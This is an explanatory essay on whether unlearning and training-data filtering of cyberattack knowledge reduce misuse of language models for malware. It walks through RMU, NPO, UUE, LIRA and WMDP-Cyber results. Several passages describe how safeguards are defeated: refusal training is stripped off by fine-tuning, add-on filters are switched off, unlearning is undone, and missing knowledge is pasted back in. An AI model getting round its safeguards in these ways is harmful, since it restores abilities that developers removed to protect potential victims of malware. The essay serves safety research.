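# Can removing knowledge of cyberattack techniques from language models reduce their misuse for malware writing?

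## What it means to remove cyberattack knowledge from a model

Language models write text and computer code on request. Programmers use them to learn, to find faults in software and to defend networks. The same abilities could help someone write malware, which is software designed to damage, spy on or take control of a computer without its owner's consent. Developers usually respond by training models to decline such requests. A more thorough proposal is to remove knowledge of attack techniques from the model, either by altering the finished model or by keeping attack material out of its training data. Whether this would make malware harder to write depends on what it means for a model to know something and on who is asking for help.

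In the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, malware includes viruses, worms, Trojan horses and spyware. Most of the glossary's definitions of malware depend on harmful intent and lack of permission, and none requires the code itself to be unusual. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it. Some malware carries an exploit, but some relies on a person opening a malicious attachment.

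A model could help a novice write malware in several ways. It could explain how a technique works, write the code, work out why the novice's own code crashes, or advise on which method suits the target. If it runs as an agent, meaning it is connected to tools that let it run commands and read the results, it could also carry out the steps itself. Removing knowledge of attacks could eliminate one kind of help and leave another untouched, because explaining a technique requires that knowledge but fixing a crash may not.

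### How a model comes to know things

A model's weights, a long list of numbers set in stages during training, determine what it outputs. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents, and after each attempt the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the right fragment more likely. In later training, developers give the model exercises, such as repairing a broken program, and reward successful attempts, which adjusts the weights further. A model can learn skills this way that no document spelled out. Anyone who has the weights can then fine-tune the finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data.

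Suppose a developer wants a model that cannot help anybody make mayonnaise. The model will have seen mayonnaise during pretraining in recipes, chemistry lessons about emulsions, restaurant reviews and arguments about sandwiches. Those passages changed weights that the model also uses for hollandaise and salad dressing, so there is no separate mayonnaise entry to delete. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of the field, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) describe the facts in a model as entangled, so that trying to change one can damage unrelated ones. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, contrast models with databases. A developer can delete an example from the training data before training starts, but nobody can cleanly find and delete it in the weights afterward.

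### Four safeguards

Refusal training leaves knowledge in the model. For example, to stop a model from giving out a mayonnaise recipe, a developer fine-tunes it on requests for the recipe paired with polite refusals, until the model is likely to refuse.

Filters are separate programs that leave the model unchanged. They check the request before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user, and block anything that looks like malware. As Bogen and colleagues point out, a filter has to recognise whatever it blocks, so some of the knowledge probably has to stay in the surrounding system even when the model has none.

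Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. Typically the developer collects a forget set (for example, mayonnaise recipes) and a retain set (the rest of cookery), then trains the model to do badly on the first while still doing well on the second. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) defines the technique by this selectivity and distinguishes it from pruning, which deletes weights to make a model smaller without targeting any particular knowledge.

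Data filtering is the earliest step at which a developer can remove knowledge. The developer searches the training data for material on the unwanted topic and removes it before training the model. Some developers did this with cyber material for models they released in 2026.

On a developer's own servers all four can run together, and the developer can watch for abuse and close accounts. Much of that goes once the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights, run them and alter them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, go through what is left. Anyone with the weights can trivially switch off an add-on filter. Fine-tuning on a small number of examples can undo refusal training, and a few steps of fine-tuning often undo unlearning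 as well. Data filtering they rate among the most durable defences available, on the ground that nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned. (Somebody could still teach it, which is more work.)

A safeguard on a public model has to hold against the most skilled person who is willing to share a version without it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. But Tse and colleagues describe how one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in a November update, pointed to numerous open-weight models that people had fine-tuned to perform harmful tasks or to drop their safeguards.

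The high rating for data filtering rests largely on evidence from biology. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that filtering out text on biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning the material by fine-tuning as methods applied after training did. It also reports that nobody yet understands which types of capability such filtering works for, so the biology result alone does not show that filtering would work for cyberattacks.

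### Removing data and removing an ability

Even a perfect deletion can miss the point, because "remove the knowledge" is ambiguous. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, pull two meanings apart. Untraining removes the influence of particular examples. Unlearning, in their strict sense of the word, removes the whole concept or behaviour that those examples represent. Write D for the training data, S for the forget set, C for every example of the concept anywhere in D, and A(...) for the model that results from training on some body of data. Then:

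Untraining aims at A(D without S).

Unlearning aims at A(D without C).

Suppose the training set D contains a thousand mayonnaise recipes and the developer puts ten of them in the forget set. Perfect untraining produces the model that would have come from training without those ten, and that model can still write an excellent mayonnaise recipe. This is the right goal when a person asks a company to delete their private data, but the wrong one for dangerous knowledge.

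A subtraction, which Triantafillou and colleagues take over from earlier work on memorisation, shows when a single example x matters:

memorisation of x = P(right about x after training on D) − P(right about x after training on D without x)

A misprinted recipe scores high because hardly any model would reproduce the misprint without having trained on it. An ordinary recipe scores near zero because similar recipes in the training data teach the same thing. The paper illustrates this with a forget set of two circles and a star, drawn from data with many other circles and few other stars. After perfect untraining, the model gets the star wrong but still gets the circles right. Similarly, if thousands of web pages explain an attack technique, a model would presumably still know it after perfect untraining on a few of those pages.

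The two goals also require different tests. Privacy researchers often check whether an outsider can tell that a given text was in the training data. A model could pass that check for every document in the forget set and still retain the whole technique because other training documents described it.

Unlearning in the strict sense is also difficult because somebody has to decide what belongs in C. Mayonnaise recipes clearly do, but it is less clear whether to include recipes for aioli and hollandaise, or a lesson on why egg yolk holds oil and water together. The model can work out the recipe from what remains if too little is removed, but removing too much would leave it unable to help with cooking at all. Bogen and colleagues give a real case from image generation. The training data for CommonCanvas contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, yet the model could produce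 something very like him because the data included people's own photographs of him. They also give a safety example from high-school chemistry, which a person can use to derive formulas for toxic molecules. Removing all of it would take away far too much other useful knowledge.

Triantafillou and colleagues therefore limit their definition to concepts for which removing a specific portion of the training data gives a meaningful comparison. They exclude more general capabilities, such as detecting edges in an image, because these may arise from so many different examples that there is no natural portion to remove. If writing malware is mostly programming, the definition could exclude it too.

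### Hidden knowledge and absent knowledge

A model that doesn't describe a cyberattack technique when asked may have lost the knowledge, or may only have stopped producing it. The two cases look the same to someone who only asks the model questions. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of data filtering, opens with a passage from Jain and colleagues (2023), who concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. They found that it typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of those capabilities, and that further fine-tuning on a related task quickly revives them.

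Shankar and colleagues turn the distinction into a scale, and match each level to what an attacker can get at.

| Level | State of the model | Strength as a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural suppression | Ordinary prompts no longer bring out the knowledge, which may still be in the weights | Holds against unsophisticated users who can only send prompts |
| Representation-level attenuation | The knowledge is weaker inside the model, and partial recovery may be possible | Raises the cost for attackers who also know the model's design or how the developer altered it |
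| True forgetting | The model matches one trained from scratch without the data, in its answers and internally | Holds even against attackers who have the weights |

Shankar and colleagues hold that only true forgetting is a meaningful defence for hazardous knowledge, including cyberattack techniques. None of the unlearning methods they reviewed reliably achieves it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the access described in the bottom row. True forgetting is also hard to confirm because it requires training another model from scratch for comparison, which Lizzo and Heck call computationally infeasible in most cases.

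A user can supply missing knowledge for the length of a conversation by pasting it into the prompt. Bogen and colleagues call this "ununlearning", a term they take from Shumailov and colleagues. For example, someone could paste in a mayonnaise recipe from a library book and ask why the sauce has split, and the model may answer as well as if it had never lost the recipe. Tse and colleagues raise the same problem for data filtering when a model can look up documents as it works.

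### What would count as less misuse

Removal is supposed to make some person less able to do harm, so the thing to measure is how that person performs. Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with a model than with the other means at hand, such as web search. For a given user and a given task:

uplift = P(success with the model and the other means) − P(success with the other means alone)

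Suppose that 10 out of 100 novices complete a task with web search alone, 30 with web search and the original model, and 12 with web search and the model after removal. Removal has cut the model's uplift over web search from 20 percentage points to 2. Now suppose that 29 would succeed with web search and another model that is free to download and has had nothing removed. Novices who know about that model will switch to it, and if all of them do, removal prevents only 1 success per 100 novices instead of 18.

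Tse and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for this comparison. They argue that releasing an open model adds very little danger when people can already get the same help cheaply from another source. They also observe that most current evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such baselines, which means that much of the published evidence doesn't measure marginal risk.

We also have to specify the user, because how much a model adds depends on what the user already knows. Bogen and colleagues imagine a person who has a recipe for a toxic molecule and only wants a model to explain the hard parts, or to supply one missing fact that is innocuous on its own. A beginner may need an explanation that an expert would skip, and may have no use for a detail that would save the expert a week.

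A lower test score cannot establish whether removal reduces misuse. Researchers often report results on WMDP-Cyber, a public set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. That score can fall even when the knowledge is only hidden. If the knowledge is gone, a novice may still want the model mainly for debugging, or may find the missing facts with a search engine and paste them in. Bogen and colleagues note that multiple-choice questions leave no room for open-ended reasoning of that kind. A model could therefore help a particular novice about as much as before, even if its developer had halved its score.

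## The case for removal and the case against it

Supporters of removal start from a weakness of refusal training, which leaves the model knowing whatever it declines to say. Their argument goes like this:

1. Nobody can talk a model into giving away what it does not know.
2. Anyone who has a model's weights can strip out its refusals.
3. Novices depend most on the model's knowledge because they have the least of their own.
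4. An obstacle that stops only some attackers still deters.

Therefore, removing knowledge of attack techniques from a model reduces its misuse for writing malware.

No single source makes the whole argument. The premises come from people who work on different kinds of model and worry about different attackers.

### Where the case for removal comes from

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), who wrote the WMDP-Cyber questions and similar sets on biology and chemistry, argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that nobody can talk a model into giving what it doesn't know. They had closed models in mind, whose weights stay on the developer's servers. People can jailbreak such a model by writing prompts that get around its refusal training. They propose that the developer run unlearning before offering the model to users, so that anyone who jailbreaks it has no hazardous knowledge to extract. The Center for AI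 Safety's web page announcing the dataset, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, likewise contrasts unlearning with safeguards that only teach a model to withhold what it knows.

Li and colleagues also give a reason to think that removing a little knowledge could have a large effect. A cyberweapon has several components, such as the part that spreads it and the part that does the damage, so they expect removing knowledge of components to reduce the hazard. Suppose a novice with a model's help has an 80% chance of getting each of three components to work, and the chances are independent. The chance of getting all three to work is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If removal cuts one of those chances to 20%, the overall chance falls to about 13%.

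Their evidence about novices supports the argument for removal less well. They cite a concern that AI coding assistants may make it easier for novices to carry out cyberattacks, but removal is supposed to preserve coding help. They also observe that writing an exploit for a valuable target can take skilled people years, while far less skilled people can use it once someone has packaged it as a tool. A novice who has such a tool may not need much attack knowledge from a model.

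The premise that refusals can be stripped out matters most for open-weight models, and the people who press it tend to favour data filtering. O'Brien and colleagues claim in their subtitle that filtering "builds tamper-resistant safeguards" into such models. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) agree that filtering resists fine-tuning better than unlearning does, and they tried to strengthen it by interleaving pretraining on filtered data with steps that trained the model to do worse on the unwanted subject. With this method, a model with one billion weights needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to match an unfiltered model as it did with filtering alone. The unwanted subject was medicine, so we can't infer from this result how much harder it would be to restore cyberattack knowledge.

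Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has applied the idea to a commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. When it announced the model in October 2026, it said that it had removed cyber-related material from the training and planned to publish the weights by November 4. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the choice to the risk that people will strip the filters from open weights. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company wants to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This aim concerns what the most capable models can do, so it doesn't depend on the premise about novices.

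### Whether the conclusion follows

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, partly because the argument uses "knowledge" in two senses. The knowledge novices depend on includes how to write a loop, open a network connection and read an error message, but the conclusion is only about attack techniques. A novice who needs only ordinary programming help would rely heavily on the model and lose nothing if the developer removed the attack techniques.

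A model with no stored account of an attack technique could still derive it from the information that remains after removal. This weakens the claim that nobody can get information out of a model that doesn't contain it.

People with access to a model's weights can use fine-tuning to undo unlearning as well as refusal training. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) starts from this problem, and Li and colleagues concede that their own method does not stop people from putting the knowledge back into open models. Access to weights is therefore a reason to prefer removal only if restoring the knowledge is harder than stripping out refusals. Even then, one team could do that work and share the restored model.

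### The case against removal

The sceptics' argument has five premises:

1. Malware is ordinary programming put to a bad use.
2. A model can assemble a harmful ability from harmless knowledge.
3. Users can supply missing facts themselves or find them by searching.
4. Defenders need the same knowledge as attackers.
5. Other models that still have the knowledge remain available.

Therefore, removal does not prevent the misuse of language models for writing malware.

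The claim about assembling harmful abilities is central to *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* by Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025). They distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from a capability, which arises when a model combines many pieces of knowledge, possibly from different fields. They consider unlearning most promising for privacy, where the developer can identify the data to remove. It is harder when the knowledge is spread over many documents, and harder still when the same knowledge is safe or dangerous depending on who has it. Capabilities are the hardest case because nobody can trace them to particular training examples.

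Barez and colleagues apply this to cybersecurity, but cautiously. They write that models "may reconstruct" cyber capabilities after unlearning by recombining the harmless knowledge they retain. Their more specific example, of a model rebuilding exploits from basic programming concepts, appears in a list of things evaluators should check for, and they report no experiment of their own in which a model did this. The example also covers only exploits, which plenty of malware doesn't need.

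Bogen and colleagues warn policymakers more generally against expecting a model that can do "everything but X". They compare this hope to what the computer scientist Ed Felten called the fallacy of the almost-general-purpose computer. A single-purpose device such as a toaster can't design a bioweapon, but it also can't do much else. A personal computer can run nearly any program, and there is no simple, reliable way to build one that runs everything except the harmful programs. They think generative models are similar, because the ability to generalise that makes them useful also lets them get around small, targeted changes.

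Their worked examples for safety come from chemistry. They mention cyberattacks when they quote an international report that lists them among the harms unlearning might help with, and when they describe the WMDP questions. Applying their argument to malware is therefore an extension, although in one respect it fits malware better than chemistry. Bogen and colleagues point out that even with the formula for a toxic molecule, somebody still has to make it. Malware is itself software, so a model that writes good code can produce the finished product. But neither they nor Barez and colleagues show that general coding skill is enough to write malware that works against a real target.

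Bogen and colleagues describe "ununlearning," in which users supply the missing facts themselves. They mention the objection that a user could have found similar information with a search engine, but set it aside because they aren't trying to settle how much danger today's models add.

Both sides accept that removing this knowledge could hurt defenders. Li and colleagues write that unlearning dual-use knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers, "especially in cybersecurity". *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) states the sceptical position in its title. Barez and colleagues add that a model without a detailed understanding of vulnerabilities might fail to recognise and avoid them in new settings, which would harm programmers who rely on it for secure code. Li and colleagues propose giving ordinary users the altered model while approved security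 professionals use the original through the developer's servers. The developer would then have to verify who its customers are and what they intend.

NIST has tested two open-weight models that could do part of the work of developing exploits, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 and its rival GLM-5.2. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work. Moonshot has since released the weights, according to TechInformed, and nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded.

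### Preventing misuse and reducing it

The sceptics need only one attacker who gets around removal to show that it doesn't prevent misuse. If any one of their premises about programming, assembly, missing facts or rival models is true, a determined person could get around it.

But supporters can give up the word "prevent" and lose very little. Let N be the number of people who would write working malware with the original model. Let a be the share of them who would still succeed with the altered model, whether because it worked out the missing technique or because they supplied it. Let b be the share who would fail with the altered model but succeed by some other means, such as a rival model. Then:

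people stopped = N × (1 − a − b)

Removal reduces misuse if a and b add up to less than one, but it prevents misuse entirely only if both are zero. Suppose that N is 1,000, that half of these people succeed with the altered model anyway, and that another 45% succeed by switching to a different model. Removal then stops 50 people and fails to stop the other 950.

To show that removal doesn't reduce misuse at all, the sceptics therefore need much stronger premises. They argue that a user can supply the missing facts, but they would have to show that every user who matters will. This is doubtful for novices, because somebody who doesn't know that a technique exists may not know what to search for. They would also have to show that the altered model will reliably assemble a harmful ability for whoever asks, and Barez and colleagues claim only that it may. The premises about ordinary programming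 and rival models are more promising. If a competent coding model can write nearly all the malware that novices want, *a* is close to one. If a free rival is just as good and every novice knows about it, the rest goes into *b*.

The premise about defenders affects how much damage malware does. It has no direct bearing on a or b, because weaker tools for defenders don't directly help anyone write malware. But if security teams fix fewer vulnerabilities because their model has become worse at finding them, the resulting harm could outweigh the benefit of stopping 50 malware writers. This is the only one of the five premises that could show that removal does more harm than good.

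The objection that removal harms defenders also fits poorly with the other four. If attackers can easily replace the missing knowledge by searching or switching models, defenders can presumably do the same, and removal does them little harm. If malware needs no special knowledge, it is less obvious that defenders need "the same knowledge as attackers". The sceptics can answer that defenders have less freedom to switch, since a criminal can run any altered model from the internet, while a hospital's security team may have to use the one its employer approved. They can also answer that defenders need to know about vulnerabilities even when malware writers don't. Both answers are reasonable, but the sceptics would need evidence for them.

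Hardly anyone disputes that unlearning is an incomplete solution. Li and colleagues call it one piece of a larger solution, and Barez and colleagues call it "one component in a broader safety framework". Bogen and colleagues say it can perhaps make some unsafe outputs less likely but cannot guarantee anything about what people do with a model. Stephen Casper is an author of both *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* and *Deep Ignorance*, the study of data filtering by O'Brien and colleagues.

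Moonshot claims something weaker than a reduction in misuse. ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) reports that the company admits Kimi K3.1 Pro can still identify security flaws, but says it does so less well than other advanced models already available. A developer could avoid extending the frontier and still release a model that helps attackers more than its last one did. In Moonshot's own unverified test, Kimi K3.1 Pro outperforms its predecessor at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

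### The questions of fact that divide the sides

The disagreement that remains is mostly about five things that people could in principle find out:

1. Can a developer take the knowledge out? If removal only hides it, removal loses its main advantage over refusal training.
2. Is it the knowledge that malware writing needs? Removal could work perfectly and stop nobody if novices mainly want help with ordinary code.
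3. Does the knowledge stay out? For a closed model, the developer can control who fine-tunes it. For an open-weight model, the answer depends on how much it costs to restore.
4. What does removal cost? The loss to defenders and ordinary programmers has to be set against the number of attackers stopped, and a small loss for each of millions of programmers could outweigh a modest benefit.
5. Would attackers simply go elsewhere? This depends on how good the available rivals are and on whether novices know about them, and the answer could change with each new release.

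## Removing knowledge from a finished model

Researchers often judge cyber unlearning by WMDP-Cyber scores, so their claims depend heavily on what its questions ask.

### What WMDP-Cyber tests

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions. They first set out how a model might help an attacker, then asked about what the attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Producing these questions and the companion sets on biology and chemistry cost over $200,000.

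Li and colleagues couldn't ask directly about the most dangerous knowledge, because publishing those questions would have helped attackers. They asked instead about knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms part of it, so the answers are indirect evidence of whether a model has the dangerous knowledge.

The 1,987 questions cover some background knowledge and four stages of an attack:

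| Part of the test | What the attacker does at this stage | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | (General security concepts) | 271 |
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target | 20 |
| Weaponisation and vulnerability discovery | Finds vulnerabilities and writes exploits for them | 1,242 |
| Exploitation | Launches the exploit to deliver harmful code | 272 |
| Post-exploitation | Keeps control of the machine without anyone noticing | 182 |

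More than 60% of the questions concern finding vulnerabilities and building exploits. Li and colleagues focused on this stage because it is often the hardest part of an attack and models may be especially useful for it. But not all malware carries an exploit, so the test measures exploit knowledge better than knowledge of malware writing in general.

Each question has four possible answers, one of them correct, so a model that only guesses will score about 25%. Because there are so many questions, guessing would give a score between 23% and 27% about 95% of the time.

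Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker. They don't think a high score necessarily means a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to put the facts together into a working attack.

### Gathering the forget set

Li and colleagues kept the test's 1,987 questions out of the unlearning process and collected separate text on the same topics. A model trained to get those questions wrong could fail the test and still have the rest of its attack knowledge.

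To build the forget set, researchers searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code and documents, for passages on subjects such as evading detection and bypassing firewalls. Another language model, Mixtral-8x7B, then rated from 0 to 10 how much detailed, usable instruction for attacks each passage contained. Only passages that scored 9 or 10 went into the set. Passages that merely discussed attacks were supposed to score lower.

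Easley and Farquhar (2025) report in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* that many of the documents still look like copies of whole GitHub pages, with zero to three meaningful sentences among the menus and buttons. They turned the useful parts into questions and answers before using them.

### How RMU works

Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). A language model consists of a stack of layers. As the model processes text, each layer computes numbers, called activations, from those of the layer below, and the top layer's activations determine the output. RMU disrupts the activations partway up the stack, but only when the text is about the unwanted subject.

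It goes like this:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model for comparison.
2. Choose one layer, and pick a random direction for its activations. The direction stays the same throughout.
3. Run a passage from the forget set through the model being altered, and measure how far the chosen layer's activations are from a point a long way out in the random direction.
4. Run a passage from the retain set through both models, and measure how far apart their activations are at that layer.
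5. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce both distances, then repeat with new passages.

The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, has two parts:

L = F + α × R

F = average over forget text of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

R = average over retain text of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here t is a token, a small fragment of text that a model processes as one unit. h(t) is the list of activations the altered model produces for that token at the chosen layer, and h₀(t) is the corresponding list from the frozen original. u is the random direction, written as a list of numbers whose squares add up to one, and c sets how far the target lies along that direction. The bars with the small 2 mean the squared distance between two lists, which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Both averages run over the tokens in each passage and then over the passages. α is the weight given to the retain part.

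Suppose a layer had only two activations, with u equal to (0.6, 0.8) and c equal to 10, so that the target is (6, 8). A token from a mayonnaise recipe currently produces (2, 5). Its squared distance from the target is 4² + 3², or 25. A token from a bread recipe produced (3, 1) in the original model and now produces (3, 2), a squared distance of 1. If α is 100, the loss is 25 + 100 × 1 = 125. Moving the mayonnaise token to the target would reduce the loss by 25, but undoing the small drift on bread would reduce it by 100. A large α therefore heavily penalizes changes to the model's activations on text outside the forget set. For Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model with about seven billion weights, Li and colleagues set α to 1,200.

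An earlier version of the method steered activations towards those of a novice. Li and colleagues then found that the direction made no difference, so RMU uses a random one. It works by making the activations much larger than usual, which the later layers struggle to process. RMU therefore garbles the activations when certain subjects come up, rather than replacing an expert's knowledge with a beginner's. Easley and Farquhar found that the altered models often answered in nonsense.

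Li and colleagues had collected harmless computing text on databases, operating systems and similar subjects to use as the retain set. But RMU worked better when the retain set had little in common with the forget set, because overlapping text could let the model relearn what was being removed. They used Wikipedia articles instead. These gave the method little information about how to separate attack knowledge from ordinary computing knowledge, so it also considerably damaged related harmless knowledge.

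### How other methods differ

Gradient ascent targets the model's output instead of its activations. It reverses the goal of ordinary training by increasing the model's prediction loss on the forget set, so the model gets worse at predicting that text. RMU's forget loss reaches zero when the activations match their target. Gradient ascent has no such stopping point, because the probability a model assigns to a text can always fall further, and the damage can spread to everything else the model does.

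Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is meant to limit that damage. It adapts a technique that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but uses the forget text as the rejected answer and supplies no preferred one. During training, it also compares the altered model with the original, and makes smaller changes once the altered model has become much less likely than the original to produce the forget text. As with gradient ascent, the training process determines which activations change.

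Both methods can be used with a retain set. Gradient difference, for example, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, propose a method called UUE. Like RMU, it changes activations, but it pushes them towards a different target and protects other knowledge in a different way. They insert a small component called an adapter into several of the middle layers and leave the original weights alone. At first the adapter passes activations through unchanged. To find the target, they work out what change to the activations would make the model more confident of the text it is supposed to forget, then aim for the exact opposite of the resulting activations.

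To protect other knowledge, RMU charges a penalty for drift on retain text. UUE instead looks for directions that activations on retain text hardly use, and restricts the adapter's changes to those. Write E for the change to the adapter, H for the activations on the retain text and γ for the cut-off that decides when a direction counts as hardly used. Then:

size of (E × H) ≤ √γ × size of E

The left-hand side is the disturbance to retained knowledge. A smaller γ protects that knowledge better but leaves fewer directions in which to push the unwanted knowledge. If attack text and ordinary programming text use all the same directions, the method can't change one without changing the other. The guarantee also covers only the text in the retain set.

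Once UUE has its targets, it can calculate the adapter with a formula instead of thousands of small training steps. Wang and colleagues point out that removing the adapter restores the original computation. This lets a company switch unlearning on and off on its own servers, but a developer who released an open-weight model with a separate adapter would be publishing the original model too.

### Scores in 2024

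Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open-weight models. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a collection of four-choice exam questions on many academic and professional subjects.

| Model | WMDP-Cyber before | WMDP-Cyber after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 44.0% | 28.2% | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 49.7% | 29.0% | 72.6% | 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52.0% | 30.8% | 68.2% | 67.1% |

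It is easy to misread these figures, because a model gets 25% for knowing nothing. Zephyr-7B's cyber score fell by about a third, but its lead over guessing fell by much more:

before: 44.0 − 25 = 19.0 points above chance

after: 28.2 − 25 = 3.2 points above chance

share of the lead removed: (19.0 − 3.2) / 19.0 = 83%

The model's MMLU score fell from 33.1 to 32.1 points above chance, a loss of 3%, but it fell much more on the computer-security questions.

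We can also estimate from these scores how much Zephyr-7B knew. A model that knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest should score k + (1 − k)/4. Zephyr-7B's original score of 44.0% corresponds to knowing about a quarter of the answers, and its score of 28.2% after RMU to knowing about 4%. GPT-4, which Li and colleagues tested unaltered as an upper bound, scored only 55.3%, which corresponds to about 40%. RMU had therefore suppressed a modest amount of attack knowledge in models that had little to begin with.

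Older methods did far worse on Zephyr-7B. One of them, LLMU, lowered the cyber score by 4.5 points and the MMLU score by 13.4, so it harmed general knowledge more than knowledge of attacks.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the altered models might still hold knowledge that they didn't show. They trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to pick out the right answer from each layer's activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance on questions they hadn't trained on, which Li and colleagues took as evidence that RMU does more than mask the knowledge. But they also wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes only three layers, and fine-tuning on the forget set restored the score.

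### Scores in 2026

Wang and colleagues compared UUE with the older methods on Zephyr-7B:

| Method | WMDP-Cyber | Points above chance | MMLU | Points above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.5% | 19.5 | 60.8% | 35.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3% | −0.7 | 24.3% | −0.7 |
| NPO | 34.1% | 9.1 | 44.0% | 19.0 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 5.4 | 42.4% | 17.4 |
| UUE | 33.8% | 8.8 | 48.7% | 23.7 |

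Gradient ascent removed all measurable attack knowledge, which would rank it first on the cyber results alone, but it also removed all measurable general knowledge.

Wang and colleagues conclude that UUE balances removing hazardous knowledge and keeping general knowledge better than RMU, with lower scores on the first and higher scores on the second. But their hazardous knowledge score averages the cyber and biology results. On the cyber questions alone, RMU removed more from Zephyr-7B, while UUE preserved more general knowledge, so a developer who cares mainly about malware would have to choose between the two.

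RMU looks much more damaging here than it did in 2024, but the two sets of MMLU scores aren't directly comparable. Wang and colleagues say they focused on MMLU subjects close to biosecurity and cybersecurity, where we would expect unlearning to do the most harm.

On Phi-1.5B, a smaller model, UUE lowered the cyber score from 33.4% to 28.3%, while RMU lowered it to 31.7%. MMLU was also slightly higher after UUE than after RMU. But this model started only 8.4 points above chance, so it had little attack knowledge to lose. On Yi-34B, UUE reduced the cyber score from 49.7% to 27.4% and MMLU from 72.6% to 71.0%. These results are only slightly better than the 29.0% and 70.6% that Wang and colleagues give for RMU, which are the same figures Li and colleagues published in 2024.

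The method is new, but all the models tested date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than those released in 2026. A stronger model may know many more of the answers and may be better at working out the ones it has lost, so these results don't show how well unlearning would work on stronger models.

### Why 25% is too low a target

A perfectly unlearned model should score about 25% only if every question tests dangerous knowledge. Easley and Farquhar checked a sample of 128 WMDP-Cyber questions by hand and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. One was about which command changes a file's permissions, and another was about which of several tools compresses files. Any system administrator needs to know this, and a model that has lost only its attack knowledge should still answer such questions correctly.

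They then estimated what Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model, ought to score after ideal unlearning. It had answered 58% of the questions correctly before. They assumed that it would guess on the 108 dangerous questions and do as well as before on the 20 harmless ones:

(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 = (27 + 11.6) / 128 ≈ 0.30

This puts the sensible floor near 30%. It may be somewhat higher, because the harmless questions tend to be easy. If the model could answer all 20, the floor would be (27 + 20) / 128, or about 37%. The audit relies on Easley and Farquhar's own judgement of what counts as dangerous, and its sample is small enough that the true share of harmless questions could plausibly be between about 9% and 22%.

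For Zephyr-7B, which started at 44.0%, the same calculation gives a floor of 28.0%, and RMU left it at 28.2%. For Yi-34B the floor is 28.9%, and RMU left it at 29.0%. These totals are almost exactly what ideal unlearning would produce, but they don't show which questions the models still got right, and the models' losses in computer security make it doubtful that those questions were all harmless. With this correction, gradient ascent's score of 24.3% suggests that it removed too much.

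Easley and Farquhar's own method, LIRA, targets how a model represents the user's request. They train a classifier to detect from the activations whether a request concerns the unwanted subject, then alter the model so that the classifier fails. They then retrain the classifier and repeat. LIRA reduced Gemma 2 9B's accuracy to 37%, within the target range, with no loss on MMLU. The result is a little less impressive than it sounds, because their settings stop training once accuracy falls below 38%. They also say there is no guarantee that the model has lost the knowledge rather than the ability to express it.

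Tests using written answers and multiple choice ranked the methods differently. RMU cut Gemma's multiple-choice accuracy by 24.0 points, compared with 21.2 for LIRA, but LIRA made the correct written answers much less likely than RMU did. Gradient difference made them less likely still, yet multiple-choice accuracy fell by only 1.1 points. A person reading only that model's written answers might have concluded that it had lost all the knowledge, when it could still pick out nearly as many correct answers from a list as before.

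### What one average hides

Suppose a test covers 13 components of attack knowledge equally. After unlearning, a model scores 25% on 12 of them by guessing and 90% on the thirteenth. Its overall score is (12 × 25 + 90) / 13 = 30%, which matches the sensible floor on WMDP-Cyber even though the model has kept almost all of one component.

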